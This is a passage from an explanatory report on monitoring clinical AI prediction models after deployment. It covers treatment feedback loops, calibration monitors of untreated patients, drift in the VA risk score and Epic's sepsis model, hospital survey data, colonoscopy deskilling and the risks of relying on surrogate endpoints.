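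The alarm threshold was set so that the model always caught 90% of deaths. When warnings saved only 5% of the patients correctly predicted to die, a single retraining cut specificity from 44% to 27%, which would mean many more false alarms on a ward. The final paper reports that one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39% of its original value, depending on the conditions.

That effect is surprisingly large for so few altered records, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly marked as safe would die of neglect because staff relied on the model. Among 1,000 admissions with 100 deaths, the warnings would save four or five people and neglect would kill about four. These neglect deaths are hard to predict because the patients looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to raise far more alarms.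 The researchers say that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but the 5% figure shouldn't be read as the effect of successful treatment alone.

One model can also make another less accurate. The researchers simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because some patients in its training data had arrived with dangerous signs but survived after the kidney model prompted treatment. When both models ran at once, acting on one model's prediction made some of the other's predictions out of date, which reduced their effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

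Vaid and colleagues tried giving the new model data on which patients had been treated because of a prediction, and also tried excluding those patients. Neither fully restored performance. Both remedies require a hospital to record which predictions its staff acted on, and the researchers recommend starting immediately. Never retraining a model is also risky, because patients and practices change. During the first wave of COVID-19, patterns of sepsis alerts changed and one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

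This applies mainly to models that predict future events. Most AI devices are in radiology, where the software usually looks for something already present, such as a tumour, and later treatment can't change whether it was there when the scan was taken. These devices have a related problem called verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy when the software flags a scan, so a cancer it missed may remain unconfirmed until it causes symptoms.

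### Monitoring only the patients nobody treated

In their 2022 paper comparing a CUSUM with retraining, Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, looked for a way to monitor accuracy even when treatment changes patients' outcomes. They start from the idea that a model predicting what will happen under standard care should be checked only against patients who received only standard care, because no extra treatment has altered those patients' outcomes.

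Untreated patients aren't typical. Doctors treat those with high predicted risks, so most untreated patients have low ones, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. An overall measure such as the AUC can therefore rise or fall among untreated patients even when the model is as good as ever. Feng and colleagues instead monitor calibration at each level of risk. If 30% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event, the model is well calibrated at that level, whether there are 500 such patients or 50.

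This works if either of two conditions holds:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same prediction, those whom doctors treated would have done no better or worse without treatment than those whom doctors left untreated. The monitor can also take account of other recorded factors that influence doctors. The condition fails if a doctor notices something that isn't in the data, such as grey skin, and treats that patient.
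- **Selection bias that stays constant over time.** Doctors may pick out the sicker patients, as long as the effect on the comparison doesn't change. Suppose that of all patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% would have the event without treatment, but among those left untreated only 24% do. If that figure later rises to 29% and the gap is still six points, the true risk has risen by five points.

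A constant gap is the weaker requirement, but it is doubtful when harm is slow, because doctors' habits also change slowly. A doctor who begins to suspect the model may rely more on her own judgement and get better at spotting sick patients whose risk it underestimates. The patients she leaves untreated will then be healthier, which hides the model's decline. In a simulation where this happened exactly when the model got worse, the monitor lost 30% of its power. Feng and colleagues consider that timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the decline began, but a change in doctors' behaviour can hide a gradual decline without exact timing.

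### A CUSUM with moving limits

The monitor is a new version of the CUSUM chart, which the researchers call "score-based". In its simplest form, it adds up the gaps between outcomes and expected risks. A patient with an expected risk of 10% adds 0.9 if the event happens and subtracts 0.1 if it doesn't. After each patient, the software checks every date on which the model might have changed and finds the one with the largest total gap since then. Unlike an ordinary CUSUM, the monitor doesn't require the analyst to decide in advance how large a harm to look for.

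The alarm limit has to change with the mix of patients. Outcomes for ten patients with a 50% risk vary much more by chance than outcomes for ten with a 2% risk, so a limit that suits one group would be wrong for the other. The software repeatedly simulates outcomes for the untreated patients seen so far, assuming that the model's calibration hasn't changed. It then sets the limit so that only a planned share of the simulations would have raised an alarm by that point.

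If the model's initial calibration is unknown, the method estimates it from a first group of patients and updates the estimate as more patients arrive. In simulations, the method produced too many false alarms when this first group was small. Updating the estimate may also hide a slow decline, as Steiner and colleagues warned.

For a system that retrains itself, the hospital must also keep the patients used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring. Otherwise a run of unlucky outcomes would both raise the charted value and change the next version's predictions. The gaps for later patients would then depend on the gaps for earlier ones, and the calculated limits would be wrong. Separating the patients leaves fewer for both retraining and monitoring.

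Even with separate data, the false-alarm rate depends on the type of model. With a target rate of 10% and a stable population, a simple regression model that was continually retrained set off alarms in 10% to 16% of simulations. A more complex model based on decision trees did so in 19% to 24%, because its calibration was always slightly off at some levels of risk.

### The test on nausea after surgery

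Feng and colleagues tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, and counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Then they locked the model, used 200 patients to set up the chart, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019.

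The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May. The researchers list three possible reasons: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery during the pandemic, and the virus had affected many people's health. The chart can't distinguish between these. The researchers had also set the chance of a false alarm at 20%, so the alarm by itself is modest evidence, although its timing makes a real change plausible.

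The researchers then let the model retrain after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The chart raised no alarm, and the AUC recovered from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63. This is encouraging, but the two runs aren't directly comparable. Splitting the data made the chart take longer to set up, so monitoring began only in October 2020, after the apparent change in May. The result also shows how little calibration guarantees, since a model with an AUC of 0.63 is still poor at identifying who will be sick.

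Nausea after surgery also appears quickly. The method assumes that hospitals know each result immediately, and the researchers leave delayed reporting to future work.

### Why growing trust delays detection

The more doctors trust a model, the fewer high-risk patients they leave untreated. If doctors in the hypothetical network treat half of the patients above the alert threshold, the monitor can use the untreated half. If they later treat 95%, only 5% remain, and collecting the same number of untreated patients takes ten times as long.

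Feng and colleagues simulated doctors with three levels of trust in a model's predictions. The doctors either ignored the predictions, treated patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model's errors grew most among the patients at highest risk, more trust delayed the alarm substantially. When the errors were as large among low-risk patients, trust made little difference and may even have helped, because many affected patients stayed untreated.

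For a ward alert, high-risk patients matter most, but when clinicians trust a good model and act on its predictions, those patients drop out of the data used to monitor it. The researchers suggest warning staff against relying too heavily on the model or, where it is ethical, withholding its recommendations for some randomly chosen patients.

### Choosing what to monitor

A follow-up by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several monitors for a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high risk can book a follow-up appointment within five days, which may prevent the readmission. The monitors differed in what they required of the model:

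- **Average accuracy:** enough of its positive and negative predictions must be correct across all patients.
- **Accuracy in subgroups:** the same must be true within each group of patients chosen in advance.
- **No overconfidence:** in no group may its predictions be more extreme than the true risk, beyond a small tolerance.

The researchers tested each monitor with ordinary records and with data in which chance partly determined who got an appointment. They also included a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. In each of 12 simulated settings, the risk of readmission suddenly rose for some or all patients.

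The naive monitor was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the accuracy it measured had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful. Its alarms are harder to interpret, though, because an alarm may mean only that the model was never well calibrated for some small group.

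Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients who had an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group. For this model, the researchers considered the overconfidence check on ordinary records a reasonable choice. The check still assumes no unmeasured confounding, which can't be confirmed from the records alone.

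### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A hospital could also test directly whether predictions affect what happens to patients. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists several approaches, including a method designed to tell whether a shift in the data was caused by the model's influence or by something external. Gower-Winter and Krempl's *Actions Have Consequences* (July 2026) proposed an experiment to run before a model is trained. Researchers assign predictions to patients at random, then compare outcomes between patients labelled high-risk and those labelled low-risk. Since the labels were random, a difference in outcomes must come from how people responded to them.

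Their formula for the number of cases needed with each label is:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 10% and 11%, N is about 7,200, roughly half the 14,750 that the standard formula gives. The new formula gives a smaller number only because it finds the sample size at which the expected result just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time.

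The researchers use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of cases available. They tested the method on standard datasets with simulated effects and on clicks in an online clothes shop, where an item's position on the page stood in for a prediction. In the menswear data, the effect was so small that the method detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000.

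Nobody has shown that this method would work in a hospital, and giving doctors random risk scores for real patients would rarely be ethical. Randomly showing or hiding a real prediction is easier to defend. The method also doesn't handle delayed outcomes. If it showed that predictions don't change outcomes, ordinary accuracy measures would be trustworthy, but the maker would also have evidence that its product isn't helping patients.

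### Why accuracy and benefit need separate monitors

Even a perfect monitor of untreated patients would miss much of the harm a system can do. A sepsis model could be well calibrated for the risk patients face without treatment, yet leave patients worse off because its alerts lead doctors to give antibiotics to many people who don't need them. Or the hospital could cut its night team, so patients with alerts get treatment too late. More of them would die, but the monitor wouldn't show this because it excludes treated patients.

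Feng and colleagues use monitors that measure how well an algorithm predicts, and note that measuring its overall effect on patients would require a different kind of randomisation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's guiding principles on change control plans, and a similar paper from the European Medicines Agency, for focusing mostly on predictive performance. They want hospitals to track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, within groups defined in advance. They consider a randomised trial the best test because before-and-after comparisons are unreliable.

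A hospital that monitored both patient outcomes and calibration among untreated patients would know better where to look for the cause of a problem. If calibration gets worse while outcomes hold steady, the fault is probably in the software or its inputs, and the maker may have time to fix it before many people are hurt. If outcomes get worse while calibration holds steady, the hospital should first check what staff do after an alert. This requires a record of whether anyone saw each prediction, what treatment followed and when.

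## What hospitals find when they monitor deployed models

Most evidence that deployed models get worse comes from researchers reviewing old records, often years after the change. One of the largest recent studies used data from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans.

### A risk score for five million veterans

Every week the VA calculates a Care Assessment Needs score for the more than five million veterans in its primary care services. The score ranks them by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and several VA offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed version of the model to the records of 7.2 million veterans and compared its predictions with what happened to them.

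| Scores calculated in December | Average predicted risk | Veterans who had the event | Events among veterans flagged as high-risk | Flagged veterans who had the event | All veterans classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

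Between 2016 and 2020, the share of flagged veterans who went on to have the predicted event fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms in the final year. Overall accuracy didn't change, because nine in ten veterans were correctly left unflagged every year. The AUC was stable too, so a VA analyst who tracked only those two measures would have missed the decline.

Nearly all of the fall occurred because the event became a fifth rarer while the VA kept flagging a tenth of its patients. If the model had caught the same share of events in 2020 as in 2016, the percentage of flagged patients who had the event would still have dropped from 18.3% to about 14.4%. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but its predicted risks had become too high.

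Kolla and colleagues link the change to the pandemic, when people stayed away from hospitals. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the drop came in the 90 days after December 2019, and only the last few weeks of that period fell in the pandemic. More veterans may also have gone to outside hospitals whose records the data didn't capture, in which case part of the apparent drift would come from incomplete records.

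The study is also evidence that some models stay steady for a while, since it found no significant change in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But the later decline took a long time to become known. The VA began using this version in January 2019, the outcomes had shifted by March 2020, and the study appeared in August 2025.

### The Epic sepsis model, then and now

Epic's sepsis model has had more outside testing than most clinical software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, using data from August 2023 to March 2025. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. While version 2 sent the alerts, version 1 scored the same patients in the background. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and it did worse than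 version 2 at every site.

Running the old version silently alongside the new one is probably the best thing a hospital can do when it installs an update. Both versions run on the same patients, with the same staff and in the same season, so a bad flu winter can't explain a difference between their scores. The comparison isn't perfect, since only the new version's alerts prompt treatment, but it is much less confounded than comparing this year with last.

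Each health system had trained version 2 on its own past patients, and the results varied a good deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At those settings, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. The four health systems were in effect using different models under the same version number, so a fault could develop at one without showing up at the others.

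The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and its measured performance also depends on whether an analyst evaluates it once per patient or once per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC for version 2 of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score. A hospital that switched methods between two annual reviews could mistake the switch for a sharp drop in the model's performance.

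Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had stated. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The results came out in June 2021, about three years after the release. Nobody had measured the model at Michigan when it was new, so we can't tell whether it had got worse there or had never worked well.

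A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients suggests why the model had looked better to its maker. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explains that the model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when a clinician already suspected it. A hospital that includes those late predictions in its monitoring will overrate the model every month, and that consistency will hide the error.

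Epic's other models show a similar gap between stated and measured performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, by researchers at Northwell Health in New York, pooled 22 outside studies covering 2.3 million patients. No model averaged an AUC above 0.79, TechTarget reports, and results were lower and more variable than Epic's own results. Most of these studies tested the first versions of the models.

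Many hospitals have been slow to replace the old sepsis model. In August 2025, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### The alarm that nurses noticed

Nurses made the quickest detection in any of these studies. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

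The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may well have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Michigan reasonably paused the alerts because they had become a burden, but we can't infer much from that about whether patients were being harmed.

Nurses' complaints can reveal that a model sends too many alerts, but not that it sends too few. If alerts fall slightly each month, the ward gets a little quieter and nobody has a reason to complain. In the invented hospital network, the update that missed 6% of deteriorating patients would draw no complaints for the same reason.

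### Models that drifted in other ways

A deployed model can fail quietly by flagging too few patients. In January 2019, doctors at a large academic cancer centre began using software that estimated each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk was at least 10%, the software prompted the doctor to consider talking to the patient about end-of-life care. In *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the software identified substantially fewer high-risk patients during the pandemic, and that the decline lasted.

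In their early analysis of 237,336 appointments, the researchers reported that the model had missed 41% of the patients who died before the pandemic and 57.5% of those who died in the later part of 2020. The likely reason is that more patients had appointments by video and fewer had blood tests. The model gave patients without a recent blood test an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14% for those with one, so patients with missing tests appeared healthy. The overall death rate had hardly changed, so counting deaths would not have revealed the problem.

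In the published version, the researchers concluded that calibration and overall discrimination (how well the model ranks patients) had not markedly declined. Both results can be true, because a model can rank patients well on average and still score many of them just below the threshold for a prompt. The researchers advised caution in retraining on pandemic data, since a model refitted to those months could learn to rate patients without blood tests as safe.

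Models for kidney injury declined more slowly. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from VA admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept ranking patients well by risk but increasingly overestimated that risk as kidney injury became less common. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that also covers models for death within 30 days, reports that calibration drifted less in random forests and neural networks than in regression models. These were research models, so no hospital had to withdraw them. Davis and colleagues have since developed a monitor that detects when calibration worsens and selects recent patients for refitting the model.

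*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports the same pattern of stable ranking and worsening predictions in a replay of six years of emergency visits. A model trained on 2016 and 2017 data kept an AUC of about 0.87 from 2018 to 2023. But its forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, compared with almost none in training. Most of this error developed between 2020 and 2022. AUC was the wrong measure for planning beds because bed managers rely on the total number needed.

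### What each monitoring tool takes for granted

Hospitals have four main ways to check a model in use, and each depends on an assumption that slow harm can break.

The easiest method is to test for drift in the inputs. Software compares this month's patients with a reference group, one input at a time, and raises an alarm if the two groups differ by more than a set amount. Kolla and colleagues counted an input as shifted if its average had moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, which for the veterans' ages would be about 20 months. Radiology departments can run similar checks on each scan. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) lists the type of scan, the body part, the scanner settings and the image quality as things to check. These checks don't need a diagnosis, so the results are available the same day. They assume that any important change will show in the inputs and that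 the shifts they detect are important.

Large hospitals get too many alarms if they rely on statistical significance. In the invented network, with 25,000 admissions under each version, a five-month rise in patients' average age would be statistically significant. If the network tested 50 inputs every quarter at the 5% level, two or three would raise an alarm each time by chance.

A slower method is to wait for the outcome and measure accuracy directly. This assumes that staff record outcomes the same way throughout, which may not have been true at the VA. The method is also subject to confounding by treatment, because the model's alerts may have changed the outcomes.

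Expert review suits software that reads images. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, British researchers discuss software that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays it cleared. This check depends on the radiologists reading the images correctly. The sample also has to be random, because doctors who choose which images to check will pick the ones that look odd.

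The sample also has to be large. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays a month and is wrong about one in 200, and radiologists re-read 500 of them. They will find two or three errors a month. If the error rate doubles to one in 100, detecting the change with 80% power requires about 4,700 re-read X-rays from before it and another 4,700 from after. Each set would take more than nine months to review. Re-reading 2,000 a month would cut that to about ten weeks, but the software would then save the radiologists much less time.

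Statisticians can also estimate accuracy without outcome data. If a model flags 1,000 patients whose predicted risks average 35%, about 350 of the alerts should be correct if the model is well calibrated. If the average for flagged patients falls to 30% the next month, the analyst concludes that a larger share of alerts will be false. The calculation takes seconds, but it assumes that about 35% of patients with a predicted risk of 35% still have the predicted outcome. That assumption fails when the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes shifts, which is the kind of change a hospital most needs to detect.

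In the VA's figures, the average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020. An analyst who trusted the predictions would have expected the same number of events in both years, but the number fell by a fifth.

Cardoso and colleagues describe two related checks that also don't need outcomes. One tracks the spread of a model's outputs over time, and the other gives the same scan to several independent models to see whether they agree. Agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share a weakness. If they all learned from scans made on older machines, they could misread scans from a new machine in the same way.

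### Whether input alarms point to real trouble

In the VA study, 19 inputs had shifted by 2020, including hospital stays, telephone appointments and blood tests. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model with all of these inputs removed, and also with one type removed at a time, but the decline was just as large. The alarms had gone off at roughly the right time, but the arithmetic above shows that the decline came mainly from the outcome becoming rarer, which no test of the inputs measures.

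Inputs can also shift while accuracy holds. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested several drift detectors on chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Some detectors picked up the change in the images when COVID-19 arrived, but the model reading them performed about as well as before. Detection also depended heavily on the number of images available. The researchers concluded that performance is a poor guide to whether data have drifted. For a hospital worried about patients, it is at least as important that drift is a poor guide to performance, because an alarm about the data may call for no action.

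Sometimes an input change coincides with a real loss of accuracy. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite a study of intensive care records in which models for predicting death suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. The new system stored the same facts under different names and in different formats, so a simple check of the inputs should catch this kind of fault within a day. Counting the gaps in the data would also have helped with the cancer centre's missing blood tests.

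Input tests therefore seem most useful for finding broken data feeds and missing measurements. They give much weaker evidence about gradual change in patients or treatment. Okunola reaches a similar view in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows*, arguing that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters to patients, while direct monitoring needs outcome data that hospitals may not have.

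Even a real drop in a performance measure may not mean that the model has become worse. When one hospital began live use of a model that predicts death after surgery, the model's AUC fell modestly. However, the model had been trained on both inpatients and outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients (*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model*). Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so they are easy to classify, and leaving them out can lower an unchanged model's AUC.

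### Doctors change too

All of these tools monitor the software, but the people using it can also change over time. The best-known evidence of this is a Polish study.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it in only some procedures. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

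Before they started using AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI pay less attention when it isn't there.

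The size of the drop is a reason for doubt as well as concern, because it would be surprising if doctors with that much practice lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months. Patients were not randomly assigned to have AI, so those examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centres also got much busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and doctors in a hurry may miss more adenomas.

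Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI system was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't. AI has raised detection in many randomised trials, so a lower rate with AI than before suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. These changes seem at least as likely as lost skill to explain the drop, although the study can't rule out either explanation.

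Whichever explanation is right, the study shows why a hospital needs to measure its results before it switches the software on. A hospital that compared its procedures with and without AI in early 2022 would have found a three-point advantage for AI. Only the figures from before AI was introduced show that both groups were below the earlier rate. Doctors who use AI for some procedures and not for others aren't a stable comparison group. Adenoma detection is also a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is cancer.

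### How many hospitals check

Since 2023, a survey funded by the American government has asked hospitals whether they check their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and in 2024 it added a question about monitoring after installation. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a report from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), found that 71% of hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI within their electronic records. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after installation.

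Fewer hospitals check all or most of their models, with 71% checking them for accuracy, 57% checking for bias and 58% monitoring them after installation. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also reports 58% for monitoring, based on a separate analysis of the same survey. Respondents at another 18% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone monitored their models. That may be the most worrying answer, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

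Hospitals with more resources do more checking. The table shows the share of AI-using hospitals that evaluate or monitor all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
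| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems, which limits the number of patients exposed to unmonitored models. The American Hospital Association wants federal agencies to offer training, technical help and possibly grants to hospitals that lack the staff to monitor AI.

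These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. Only about half of them responded, and the survey doesn't define monitoring. A hospital that runs a monthly accuracy report and one that asked a few doctors for their opinion could both answer yes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes monitoring in practice as often consisting of informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. The survey also had no question about patients' outcomes, so it can't show how many hospitals compare deaths or complications before and after an update.

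In the 2025 survey, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About 73% used generative AI to write notes from recordings of appointments, and 42% used it to draft messages to patients. Measures such as the AUC don't apply to a drafted message, so even a hospital that monitors its sepsis model well may have no way to monitor these newer products.

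### What the guidance asks for

Hospitals have had national guidance on monitoring deployed AI only since September 2025. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, assess it for risk and bias, train staff, and keep monitoring it after installation, more closely for riskier uses. They also recommend that hospitals report AI safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

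The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how large a decline should trigger action or how long to follow patients. That flexibility makes sense for guidance meant to cover both billing tools and sepsis alarms, but a hospital could follow all of it and still check only accuracy, using whichever measure its vendor supplies. Accreditation could eventually give the recommendations more force, because hospitals take the Joint Commission's inspections seriously.

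None of the hospital programmes in these studies and surveys routinely links each version of a model to patients' outcomes months later. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found that direct evidence on live monitoring was limited, came mostly from a few studies in rich countries, and included few comparisons of patient outcomes. ECRI's project for the FDA could add to this evidence.

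The necessary data may already exist in some places. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model know when it replaced the first, which patients it scored and who died within 30 days. Wong, Currey and colleagues published the death rates, but they designed their study to test predictions and say it can't show the effect on mortality.

The main obstacle for any one hospital would be having too few patients. MetroHealth in Cleveland had 1,850 patients with sepsis in about a year, and 12% of them died within 30 days. Detecting a rise to 13.2%, a tenth more deaths, would take about 12,000 sepsis patients under each version, or more than six years of admissions per version. The 731 hospitals on version 2 could reach that number far sooner by pooling their records. They would also have to record which locally trained model produced each patient's score, because the version number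 alone doesn't identify it.

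## When an early measure can stand in for a late outcome

Pooling hospitals' records provides more patients, but a one-year outcome still takes a year to observe. Many monitors therefore use a surrogate, a measure that can be collected quickly and used in place of the delayed outcome. Diabetes doctors follow blood sugar because blindness and kidney failure take years to develop, and colonoscopy clinics count the growths they find because cancers may not appear for a decade. Surrogates can save a lot of time, but some have been wrong about whether patients were doing better or worse.

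### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition, which *Informed decision-making*, a review of these methods, sets out. A surrogate is valid for a particular treatment if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the final outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions:

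- The treatment changes the final outcome.
- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The surrogate predicts the final outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they had.

The last condition is P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate). It means the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate, which is a much stronger requirement than the surrogate predicting the outcome. A hospital can check prediction in its ordinary records, but to check this condition it needs data on patients who had different treatments and whose final outcomes it already knows.

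Suppose a new version of the alert model in the invented network prompts nurses to give intravenous fluid earlier. The hospitals use low blood pressure on the first day as a surrogate for death within 90 days. Under the old version, 200 of every 1,000 patients have low blood pressure, and 30% of them die, compared with 5% of the other 800. The new version halves the number of patients with low blood pressure. The effect on deaths depends on why those patients were dying.

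| Version | Patients with low blood pressure | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 100 |
| New, if low blood pressure itself causes the extra deaths | 100 | 75 |
| New, if low blood pressure is only a sign of severe illness | 100 | 100 |
| New, if it is only a sign and the extra fluid kills 20 people | 100 | 120 |

If low blood pressure causes the extra deaths, the 100 patients who avoid it now have a 5% risk of dying instead of 30%. If it is only a sign, their blood pressure looks better but 30% of them still die. A monitor that counts cases of low blood pressure would show the same large improvement in all three situations.

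The bottom row is an example of the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines this as a case where the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In this row, patients with low blood pressure still die about three times as often as the others, so a hospital that checked only whether the surrogate predicts death would find nothing wrong. According to the paper, the usual statistical tests of a surrogate can't fully exclude the paradox.

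A surrogate can also fail by staying the same while patients are harmed. If an update delays treatment only for people whose blood pressure is normal, deaths will rise but the monitor will show no change. This failure matters at least as much as the paradox for detecting slow harm.

Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria may not cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that something else, such as frailty, can affect both. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 checklist, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. They are still useful for testing an argument, because they show what a manufacturer is assuming when it reports only an early measure.

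### CAST and ACCORD

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems, so drugs that suppress the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* tested three of these drugs. Its 1991 report covers encainide and flecainide, which the researchers stopped early because too many patients were dying. The trial randomised only patients in whom the drugs could suppress the extra beats, so the surrogate measure, the frequency of extra beats, had already improved.

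After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of these two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients taking them died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems, so tracking those as additional early measures would have given no warning either.

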